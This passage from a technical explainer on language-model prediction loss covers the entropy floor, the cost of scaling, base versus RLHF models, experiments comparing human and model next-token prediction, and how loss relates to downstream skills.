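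The corrections lowered the loss by at most 0.34 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best correction lowered it by 0.0001 bits per byte, about a thousandth of the model's estimated distance from the floor. In a separate test of Pythia and Qwen models, confidence in the top guess differed from how often that guess was right by an average of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. These results do not prove that the models are perfectly calibrated, because more flexible corrections might reveal further errors.

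A model can be well calibrated at almost any distance from the floor. Pythia-14M, a very small model, had a loss nearly three times the estimated floor, but no correction lowered it by more than 0.2 percent. Its predictions are well calibrated but leave out much of the information in the context. For a perfectly calibrated model, the reducible loss is exactly the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction.

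### What it costs to halve the distance

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, multiplying the number of parameters by k divides the size term by k^α. Halving that term therefore requires k = 2^(1/α), which is about 7.2 for an exponent of 0.35. The same holds for data, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 7 times the parameters and 7 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it rises about 50-fold. A second halving would bring the total increase in compute to around 2,500-fold.

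Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.157 nats per token. Halving that would take about 510 billion parameters, up from 70 billion, and 9.3 trillion training tokens, up from 1.4 trillion. The total loss would fall by only 4 percent, because most of it is irreducible.

Increasing only parameters or only data would be far less effective. More data alone could never halve Chinchilla's reducible loss, because the model-size term makes up more than half of it. Halving it with parameters alone would take over 10,000 times as many. In the theory of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, even that would fail, because the scarcer resource determines the loss.

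The losses of the Delphi models suggest that a factor of 50 may be too low. The smallest model in the study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had 447 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The largest had 9.7 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, which took about 2,900 times as much compute. With the floor at 0.458 bits, the distance fell from 0.502 to 0.186 bits per byte, a factor of 2.7. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 260 times the compute, or about 170 times with the highest floor and 1,200 times with the lowest. Part of the distance may be harder to remove because these models also trained on code and mathematics but were tested only on web prose.

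All these figures assume that developers only scale up the same methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory, less than half V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek reports that the base version still needs fewer bits per byte than V4-Pro-Base on the company's own held-out texts, and it attributes part of the model's progress to better training data. The newer model already trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, so seven times as much data would be over 300 trillion tokens.

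### Why only base models belong on this scale

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which makes it more useful but worse at predicting arbitrary text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. They tested the models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions predicted all nine less well, as measured by perplexity, even though the conversations resemble the text they learned to produce.

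The RLHF models still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, so this loss of skill is not easily reversed. They also had Llama 2 and its chat version play a form of Shannon's guessing game, which depends only on how a model ranks the possible continuations. The chat version did worse there too, so overconfidence alone does not explain its higher perplexity.

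This may be because a model that answers questions benefits from settling on a few reliable ways of wording its answers. Li and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of the RLHF model's responses to it. When continuing its own text, the RLHF model gave its top guess an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. Predicting what many different people might write requires assigning probability to continuations that such a model has learned to avoid.

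Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size must always lose some ability to predict in order to gain the ability to act. They tested only two families of older models, so their experiments cannot establish this in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) provides more recent evidence consistent with this claim, but on a different task, predicting people's choices in behavioural experiments. Base models did better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison, and the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen.

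*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that further training can also weaken calibration. A chat model's loss on web pages is therefore a poor measure of how much its base model learned from text, and a higher loss does not mean the chat model is a less capable assistant.

### What is unknown about closed models

Measuring a model's loss on a chosen passage requires the probabilities it gave to each token. Anyone with enough computing power can get these from an open model. Closed models are usually available only through an interface that returns their responses, and DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that perplexity tests are impossible through such interfaces. These models have usually had further training as well, so even full probabilities would not reveal the base model's loss.

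A loss that a company publishes may not help either. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which outsiders cannot use to test other models. To place a closed model in the table above, its developer would have to run the base version on the same passages and report the loss per byte.

Scores on other tasks are a poor substitute for measuring how well a base model predicts text, because they also depend on the model's further training. DeepSeek acknowledges that its new model trails much larger systems on some scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, but those scores come from models that have had such training. A closed model could be well ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these tasks without its base version being much closer to the floor. Alternatively, its base version could have a loss below 0.481 bits per byte on the recent text, which would lower the upper bound on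 the floor and show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is still some distance above it.

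## Do language models predict text better than people do?

On ordinary web text, language models predict the next token much better than people do, and even small models do better than people. Human performance is therefore a poor guide to where the entropy floor lies, although Shannon had little else to rely on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models in two experiments. One measured how often people's best guess was right, and the other estimated their loss from the odds they gave. Most of the figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision, which added several checks that reviewers had suggested.

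### Guessing the next token

Sixty people took part in the first experiment. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, or members of the Facebook group Bountied Rationality, and they earned $30 an hour. Each person worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, on a website. At each position they guessed the most likely next token and then saw the correct one. Unlike Shannon's subject, they had only one guess per token.

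The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1/1,400 as many parameters, did better than every player, even though a few players were probably lucky. Someone who makes 50 guesses can easily score six percentage points above their usual rate by chance.

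The paper grew out of a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), which gave GPT-3's accuracy as 49 percent. In the post, one player beat a different model with 125 million parameters, but that player had made only 70 guesses. People did far worse than GPT-3 in both versions.

Roughly five hours of practice did not help. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each in that time, and their accuracy ranged from 26 to 32 percent.

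The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had already seen the test pages. GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J trained on the Pile, a collection that may include some of those pages. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore compared the models' accuracy on passages from the Pile's training set with their accuracy on held-out passages. GPT-J's top-1 accuracy was 57.9 percent on the training passages and 58.0 percent on the held-out ones, and GPT-Neo-125M's was 48.1 and 48.3 percent. Training on a passage apparently made almost no difference to top-1 accuracy. The check does not cover GPT-3, which had different training data.

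Tokens are a more serious problem for the comparison, because people do not normally read or think in them. A player has to know whether a long word is one token or several, and whether a comma comes before the next word. The website rejected strings that were not tokens, but this didn't show players how the tokenizer splits words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. It may have narrowed because unfamiliar tokens had held the players back, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

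Top-1 accuracy also gives no credit for a near miss. One reader of the post who tried the game guessed "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". A player who misses this way might still have given the correct word a high probability, and only a measure based on probabilities can reward that.

### Turning odds into a loss

No person could assign a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens at every step, so in their second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people to compare two tokens at a time. Each round showed up to 120 tokens from the beginning of a web page, followed by two candidates for the next token. One was the actual next token, and the other was generated by GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The participant stated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one.

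An answer of 80 percent means that the player considers that token four times as likely as the other. Enough of these odds determine the probability of the correct token, because all the probabilities must add up to one. If y is the correct token and h is the player's probability for each token, then:

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, including y itself. In the weather bulletins, a player who knows the true probabilities considers "wet" and "windy" each half as likely as "dry". If "dry" is the correct word, the sum is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the player's probability for "dry" is one half.

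Computing the full sum for real tokens would take about 50,000 questions for each context. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which estimates a sum from a few terms drawn at random. They drew tokens from GPT-2 small's predictions, so likely alternatives came up more often. To correct for this, they divided each of the player's odds by g(x), the probability GPT-2 small assigned to the token.

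Suppose the generator is the earlier predictor that overrates "windy".

| Word drawn | Player's odds relative to "dry" | Chance of drawing it | Odds divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| wet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| windy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |

Over many draws, the last column averages 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, which is the full sum.

With only about ten draws per context, this average would be very noisy. The researchers reduced the noise by multiplying every term by g(y), the probability that GPT-2 small gave to the correct token. The average then estimates g(y)/h(y), and its terms are all close to 1 when the player and GPT-2 small agree. In the example it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the player gave "dry" twice the generator's probability, and the player's surprise is one bit lower. Averaging over contexts gives the difference between the human loss and GPT-2 small's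 loss:

L(human) − L(GPT-2 small) ≈ average of log₂ [(1/n) Σ (g(y)/g(x)) × (h(x)/h(y))]

Here n is the number of tokens drawn for a context. Adding GPT-2 small's known loss gives the human loss, which the researchers converted to a perplexity.

### Why the reward was weighted

Players knew that one of the two candidates came from a language model, which could distort their answers. Suppose a player thinks the next word has a 50 percent chance of being "dry" and a 25 percent chance of being "windy". Based on those chances alone, the player should answer that "dry" is the real word with 67 percent probability. But suppose the player also knows that the generator overrates "windy", producing it 50 percent of the time and "dry" only 25 percent. The chance that "dry" is real and "windy" generated is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the best answer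 is 80 percent. A player who thought the generator imitated real text perfectly would always answer 50 percent, regardless of their own predictions.

Shlegeris and colleagues removed this incentive by changing the score. The new score was the logarithm of the probability a player gave to the real token, weighted by the probability GPT-2 small gave to that token. In the example, the weight is 0.25 when "dry" is real and 0.5 when "windy" is. Multiplying the two chances by these weights gives 0.0625 and 0.03125, a ratio of two to one, so 67 percent is again the best answer. The generator's probabilities cancel in the same way for any pair of tokens, so players need to know nothing about the generator.

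This works only if players understand the scoring well enough to respond to it, and some found it confusing. The researchers shifted the scale so that an answer of 50 percent earned zero points, and told players to imagine that the fake token was random. One person who tried the game still thought it was broken after losing 400 points on one answer of 30 percent. The researchers replied that such a loss is normal when GPT-2 small had assigned the real token a very high probability.

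### How reliable is the human perplexity?

People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small and the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. In the original post, they also did worse than a two-layer, 14-million-parameter model that the researchers had trained as a minimal example. The researchers took GPT-2 small's loss as known and applied the same estimator to the other models on the same contexts.

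The experiment was small, with 1,640 comparisons covering 120 contexts. According to the post, 80 of the questions came from only eight texts, so a few unusual passages could have shifted the result. A few poor players did not cause it, because people still did worse than the models when the researchers recalculated the perplexities 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players. The conclusion also held when they kept only the 84 contexts in which the correct token was a word.

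The website accepted only eleven answers, from 1 to 99 percent, which prevented players from expressing near certainty. If a player gave the correct token 99 percent against each of the other 50,000 or so tokens, the formula would give it a probability of only 0.2 percent, because the small odds add up. A good score therefore requires extreme probabilities for far-fetched alternatives. The researchers also calculated how the models would do if limited to the same eleven answers. When the researchers reduced the choice to three or five answers, the models' perplexity rose sharply, while the human figure barely changed. Players apparently gained little from having eleven answers instead of three or five.

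Shlegeris and colleagues suspect that the high human perplexity partly reflects poor calibration rather than poor knowledge of the language. Their method also treats all players as one person with a single set of probabilities, an assumption they call dubious. Disagreement between players raises the estimate. If one player's odds imply a probability of 0.5 for the correct token and another's imply 0.05, their surprisals are 1 bit and 4.3 bits, which average 2.7 bits. The formula instead averages the reciprocals of the probabilities, 2 and 20, before taking the logarithm, which gives 3.5 bits.

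Another error makes the players seem better at prediction than they are. Unlikely tokens contribute very large terms to the sum, but a sample of ten seldom includes one, so the estimated loss is usually too low. When the researchers tested two models whose true loss they knew, this error reached about half a bit with 40 draws per context. The estimate for people used far fewer draws.

These errors partly offset one another, and Shlegeris and colleagues conclude only that human perplexity is high. The gambling experiments support that conclusion. At 4.5 characters per token, the average loss in Cover and King's first experiment corresponds to a perplexity of about 140. Even the 12 players combined did considerably worse than LLaMA-7B later did on a different book with the same 27 symbols.

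Fabien Roger, who ran the second experiment, wrote after the review that the original results were slightly overstated. He seems to have become less sure how people compare with GPT-2 small, but he remained confident that people do far worse than even the smallest base models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B.

### Where the human perplexity of 12 comes from

A much lower human perplexity, about 12 per word, has also circulated. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro compared it with a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, which suggested that people still predicted text better. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (2017), in which Shen, Oualil and colleagues had not asked anyone to predict text.

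Shen and colleagues took 400 newspaper sentences, kept the first eight words of each, and had 24 language models complete them by always choosing the most probable next word. People then rated the completed and original sentences from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). A model's score was the number of sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0.

The original sentences scored 7.95. The best model, which had a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51. Shen and colleagues estimated the perplexity that would match a score of 7.95 by fitting a cubic curve to the models' results and extending it to that score, which gave 12. A cubic curve can bend sharply outside the range of the data, and they extended this one to a score more than twice as high as any model's. Scores also did not follow perplexity closely among the better models. One with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another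 with 45.3 scored 2.39.

Even if the extrapolation were sound, it would not show how well people predict text, because Shen and colleagues describe 12 as the perplexity of a model whose sentences pass as human. They note that this figure agrees with Shannon's lower bound, equivalent to a perplexity of 11.8 per word. But that bound is on the entropy of English, not on how well Shannon's subject predicted it. The comparison with GPT-3 also mixes two collections of text, because the 20.5 comes from the Penn Treebank and the 12 from the One Billion Word corpus.

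OpenAI has given an even lower figure for human perplexity, between 1 and 2, on LAMBADA, a test in which the reader uses a long passage to guess a single word. OpenAI cited no source for the figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was probably an educated guess. They add that we can learn little about prediction on ordinary web text from such a narrow test.

### Fifty people and a podcast

In a neuroscience experiment, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022) had 50 people go through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words. The average participant was right 28 percent of the time, close to the 29 percent human accuracy on web text. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6 percent of the time.

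Shlegeris and colleagues contrast this 28 percent with 36 percent for GPT-2, but they attribute the 28 percent to the 50 people as a group, when it is the average for individuals. Goldstein and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with the group's most common guess at each word. Both were right for 27.6 percent of words, only the group for 9.2 percent, only GPT-2 for 8.4 percent, and neither for 54.7 percent. The group was therefore right for 36.8 percent of words, about the same as GPT-2's 36.0 percent, though the average individual did worse than GPT-2.

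The participants could see only the last ten words, although they had already read the earlier part of the story. GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 tokens of context. The transcript is of a single story told aloud, so the result may not carry over to other text. GPT-2 is also a much weaker predictor than GPT-3, so the tie does not mean that a group of people could match later models.

The participants' most common guess matched GPT-2's first choice for 49 percent of words. GPT-2 also tended to give high probabilities to words that many participants guessed correctly, with a correlation of 0.79.

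### The dispute over fairness

Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether the contest was fair. One pointed out that when we call a program superhuman at Go, we compare it with people who have trained for years and are the best of a large population. The players here had at most a few hours of practice, and nobody had selected them for talent. The seven most practised players did no better than the others, but 500 tokens of practice is only about a page of text. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think even the best are very unlikely to beat substantially larger models.

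Another reader argued that the contest did not measure how well the brain predicts text. He said the brain constantly predicts language as part of understanding it, but people cannot consciously access those predictions and turn them into percentages. He compared the experiment to making GPT-3 play the game through a robot body, with a camera and a mouse but no training, which it would fail to do even though it predicts text well.

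Critics replied that this argument would undermine almost any contest between people and machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, would also have struggled if it had needed to see the board and move the stones itself. Others said that what matters in practice is which system predicts better, whatever its advantages. This is a good reason to care about the result, but it doesn't show how well the brain predicts.

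Goldstein and colleagues found evidence that the brain predicts words even when people are not asked to. They recorded electrical activity from the brains of nine people with epilepsy who just listened to the podcast. Information about a word appeared in the recordings up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it. We cannot tell from the recordings how often the brain's predictions are right, or therefore whether it predicts better than a language model.

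The reader who raised the objection proposed to infer how well the brain predicts text from what people can do with language. Language models acquire skills such as answering questions by learning to predict text, and people were better than GPT-3 at many of these tasks, so the reader argued that people should be better at predicting text too. Others answered that people may acquire these skills in other ways, and that much of the prediction loss comes from details of wording that hardly matter for these skills.

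Matthew Barnett, another commenter, objected to calling the models superhuman at language modelling. He thought a model should count as reaching human level when people cannot tell long passages it writes from human writing. He argued that if engineers trained a robot to play tennis by imitating experts, we would judge it by how well it played, not by how well it predicted an expert's next movement.

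The Redwood Research team behind the post replied that they had meant to compare people and models on the measure that training minimises, not on the quality of their writing. They found it interesting that GPT-2 small could outperform people on this measure while writing much worse than they do. The comparison also had a practical use for Redwood, which studies the internal workings of language models. Some researchers had suggested that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder again once they exceed it. If even small models already predict better than people, they may rely on patterns that people would not recognise.

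Barnett responded that people might still be better at the whole task because a language model is a probability distribution over whole passages. An article by a person is by definition something that people write, whereas a model's article may contain mistakes that no person would make. Another commenter pointed out that the log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a model that does better token by token also does better on whole passages. He added that if the standard is whatever a certain person writes, no machine could beat that person. Loss measures distance from the entropy floor because it depends on how much probability the model gives to text that people have actually written, but Barnett's test measures only how human the model's own writing looks.

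### Evidence from reading times

Researchers can study people's predictions without asking for them by measuring reading speed, which avoids the objection that players could not access what their brains knew. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can calculate how surprising each word is to a language model and test how well this explains the time readers spend on it. Some experiments track eye movements, and others have readers press a key to reveal each new word.

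In early studies reviewed in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026), models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From about 2022, studies of stronger models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen reproduced both trends with models of various sizes at different stages of training. On short stories and expository articles, and again on newspaper editorials, the fit to reading times improved with prediction accuracy up to a point and then worsened. A 2023 paper by Oh and Schuler, cited there, found that the fit was best after about two billion training tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

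Past a certain point, improving a language model's predictions makes them less like people's, judging by reading times. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers' hidden predictions are better than the models', because models should then become more like readers as their loss falls towards the floor. The evidence is indirect, since reading time also depends on things other than prediction. In a sentence such as "The old man the boat", readers slow down severely when they realise that "man" is a verb, while language models' predictions imply only a mild slowdown. A model can therefore fit reading times poorly because of how people process a sentence, even if it and the readers predicted the words equally well.

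Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage partly to what they remember from training. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than a person to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and to predict the town's name. In one study they cite, models were much less surprised than readers by proper names, and the difference was greater for larger models. Training on specialised textbooks improved a model's fit to the reading times of people who knew the subject, but too much of this training made the fit worse again.

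The other advantage language models have is their memory for the text they are given. When a passage occurs twice, they can predict the repeated words with probabilities close to one. People who read the same texts predicted the repeated words less accurately, and they sped up less than they would have if they had remembered the passage word for word. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions fit human reading times better.

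GPT-3 was the strongest model in the contest run by Shlegeris and colleagues, and base models have since become much better at predicting text. Repeating the contest with a current model would almost certainly produce a larger gap, but it would still leave people's abilities uncertain. Oh and Linzen call the existing data on differences between humans and models very partial, and the evidence for their explanation preliminary. They propose measuring how quickly people read a fact, then asking them whether they already knew it, and testing how well readers remember a list or a character's name after different amounts of intervening text.

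## Why can a better predictor than people lack skills that people have?

Every token has the same weight in the loss, however much it matters to a reader. A model can therefore predict text better than people do by being slightly better on almost every token, and still fail at something any adult can do. In 2022, GPT-3 was far better than people at guessing the next token, but people still wrote more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues also noted that some people still beat the models on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

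### A rare skill barely changes the average

Suppose a skill, such as keeping track of who owes money to whom, matters for one token in 10,000, and a model without it has 5 nats more loss on each of those tokens. That model gives the correct token less than a hundredth of the probability it should, but its average loss rises by 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats per token.

Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.157 nats in the newer fit, so the missing skill would account for about 1/300 of it. If halving the reducible loss takes 50 times the compute, about 2 percent more compute would lower the loss by as much as learning the skill. An improvement of 0.001 nats on half of all tokens would also lower it by the same amount. Someone who saw only the average loss could not tell which of these had happened.

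The losses on single tokens make such a gap even harder to notice. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. The loss of 5 nats in the example is 7.2 bits, so tokens that need the missing skill would be among a great many others that are predicted just as badly, often because nobody could have predicted them.

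### Models tend to learn frequent skills first

Michaud and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or a small procedure that the model has either learned or not. Some are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th most useful unit helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and each unit saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, the reducible loss after n units is proportional to the total share of the units still missing:

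L − E ∝ Σ 1/k^(α+1), summed over all k greater than n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α

The loss follows a power law like those in the scaling-law fits. It falls smoothly because it averages over many small jumps, each from learning one new unit.

One experiment tested whether this can happen, using an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. The input contained a string of 100 bits and a signal that identified the subtask. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth. Small neural networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average over all of them followed a smooth power law.

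On real text, the loss on most tokens improved gradually as the Pythia models grew, which the theory can explain only by assuming that several units help with the same token. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens according to how the smallest Pythia model would have to change to predict them better. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory implies, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in separate units.

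Later work has revised the details of this theory but kept the order in which skills are learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. In that theory, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so with α = 0.4 the hundredth most common skill takes 630 times as long as the most common one. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. With the kind of optimizer developers normally use, the hundredth skill then takes only 100 times as long as the first. The Domino model fits published scaling laws better in some respects, although the paper does not claim that it describes them fully.

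*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the reducible loss in almost the same way, as the combined frequency of all the patterns a model has yet to learn. In its theory, the number of patterns learned grows as D^(1/α), where D is the amount of data and α now stands for the whole exponent of the frequencies. With α = 1.5, a model trained on ten times the data learns 4.6 times as many patterns, which cuts the reducible loss by a little over half. The theory assumes that models learn frequent patterns first, so it is not evidence that they do.

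If the ordering is roughly right, which skills a model lacks depends on how often each skill helps to predict text. People learn many skills because they need them, but write very little about some of them. For example, people rarely describe each step of finding their way around an unfamiliar building. A model could predict thousands of frequent patterns better than people do before it learned such a procedure. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because a rare fact may take far less training to learn than a common but complicated procedure.

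### Much of the score comes from things people don't need

People also score worse at next-token prediction because they lack knowledge that would not make them better writers. Shlegeris and colleagues note that a model has to devote capacity to any feature that helps predict the next token, including features that don't affect a text's coherence.

Word frequencies are a good example. Suppose that at some point in a text both "but" and "however" would fit, and that authors in this context choose "but" 70 percent of the time. A person who considers them equally likely understands the sentence perfectly well. As a predictor, however, this person loses:

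0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats

If such a choice came up once in every 165 tokens, the mistake would raise the average loss as much as lacking the rare skill in the first example. Choices like this occur in almost every sentence of real text, and a model trained on trillions of tokens estimates how often each option occurs much better than any reader.

An unknown name or fact can add more to a predictor's loss each time it comes up than a missing skill of the kind described above. If one token in twenty depends on such knowledge, and the model's average loss on those tokens is 1 nat lower than a person's, this lowers the model's overall loss by 0.05 nats per token relative to the person's. That would offset a hundred of those missing skills. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the human contest, in which the gap narrowed when the researchers left out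 word fragments and many rare names.

### Writing needs one good continuation

Writers only have to find one plausible continuation, so they don't need to know the odds of every alternative as a predictor does. Someone who always chooses "but" over "however" can write excellent prose. A model that gave "however" no probability would have an infinite loss the first time an author used it. Shlegeris and colleagues use this distinction to explain how people could write better than GPT-2 while predicting worse.

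A model can also have a low loss and still write badly. Suppose a model matches human authors perfectly, except that it gives 1 percent of the probability at each step to tokens that make no sense. This adds −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats per token to its loss, which is small even compared with Chinchilla's reducible loss. But if the model writes 500 tokens by sampling from its own probabilities, the chance that all of them make sense is 0.99^500, or 0.7 percent. Reducing the share for senseless tokens to 0.1 percent lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats per token but raises that chance to 61 percent.

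Developers can avoid many such errors by never drawing the least likely tokens, though this also excludes some unusual but good words. A model can also correct its mistakes, which the calculation ignores. But one mistake can lead to more. Researchers measure loss by having the model predict each token from the original author's text, whereas a model that is writing has to continue from its own text, which after a mistake may be something no author would have written. Loss doesn't measure how well a model continues from such text.

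Robotics has the same problem. Developers often train robots to imitate recorded demonstrations, and can measure how well a system predicts the demonstrator's next movement. But when the robot acts on its own, a small error may bring it into a position that never occurred in the recordings. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which choosing the version of a system that predicted best could select a substantially worse one than testing the versions on the task itself. The effect may be weaker for language models, because errors in text are easier to recover from than physical errors such as dropping an object.

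### How closely skill follows loss

Loss is still a useful guide to skill. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. When two models had equal loss, a small one trained for a long time scored the same as a large one trained for a short time. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave the same result.

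On eight of the sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were school and professional exams in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and math word problems (GSM8K) in both languages. On these, every model scored no better than random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. A model can therefore improve at predicting text for a long time without visible progress at a particular skill.

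Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from marking answers right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues checked this on the exams with two finer measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, improved earlier, but it was still no better than the 0.75 a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter.

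The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the paper's mixture of texts and its tokenizer, so it can't be compared with the losses of other models. The paper also warns that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from different developers by measuring bits per character on texts too recent to be in most training data. They gave every model the same amount of context, 1,900 tokens, and matched the text to each subject, such as Python code from GitHub for programming. Average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points.

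The correlation between scores and losses depended on the text. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and losses on web pages, or between knowledge scores and losses on code. For MMLU it was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. The average loss over all kinds of writing is therefore only a rough measure of any one skill, as the example of the rare token suggests.

Some models were far from the line. The Deepseek-coder models wrote better programs than expected from their losses, perhaps because their developer had included similar exercises in the training data. The Qwen models did better than expected at mathematics. Huang and colleagues found signs that the Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training and excluded these models from the mathematics fit. This is reasonable, but it makes the correlation look stronger.

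The 31 models also all acquired their skills mainly by learning to predict text, and the larger ones generally had both lower losses and higher scores. People learned to add, argue and plan in other ways, so they don't belong on the same line. If they did, their poor predictions would put their skills below those of the weakest model. We can use the line to estimate how much better at programming a language model becomes as its loss falls, but not to work out when a model that predicts better than people will also program better than they do.

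### Why a small drop in loss can matter so much

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that models improve visibly while their total loss hardly changes because most of the loss is entropy, and the mistakes are in the small reducible part. They use a well-known sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen, so for readers the answer to "Who feared violence?" has zero entropy. A model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on this question, all of it reducible.

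Their theory treats a text as a collection of short pieces, each of which requires several skills drawn at random from a long list. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands each piece. The key assumption is that the loss on these questions is within about 10 percent of the reducible loss on ordinary text.

From this they derive how combinations of skills improve. If the model's average loss on the questions is 0.05 per piece, and a loss of at least 0.5 counts as a mistake, then at most 10 percent of pieces can contain a mistake. Halving the loss lowers that limit to 5 percent. If the pieces are then joined in random pairs, at most 10 percent of the pairs contain a mistake. Each pair of pieces requires random pairs of skills, so the guarantee for pairs of skills is now as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Another halving would extend it to combinations of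 four skills.

A list of 10,000 skills has about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for all to occur in the training text. If the theory is right, a model must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would lower its total loss by only 4 percent, but it would extend the guarantee from single skills to pairs.

The theory also allows large gaps in skill. It can guarantee, for example, that at least 80 percent of skills fail in no more than 16 percent of the texts that need them, but the others could fail much more often. And because the theory assumes a link between loss and understanding, it can't confirm that link. Arora and Goyal mention that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat in skill.

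### Equal loss, unequal skill

Recent experiments support the finding of Du and colleagues for models trained on the same data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares ways of stretching a limited supply of text. In its experiments, models of all sizes fell on one curve when their average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against their loss. Harder tasks also gave a single curve, but there performance was measured by the models' loss on the correct answers, which is similar to the loss on the other axis.

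*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which researchers chose their training methods by loss alone and looked at three science and common-sense benchmarks only at the end of the project. The methods that lowered the loss also improved the benchmark scores. But the models were small and had trained on only 200 million tokens.

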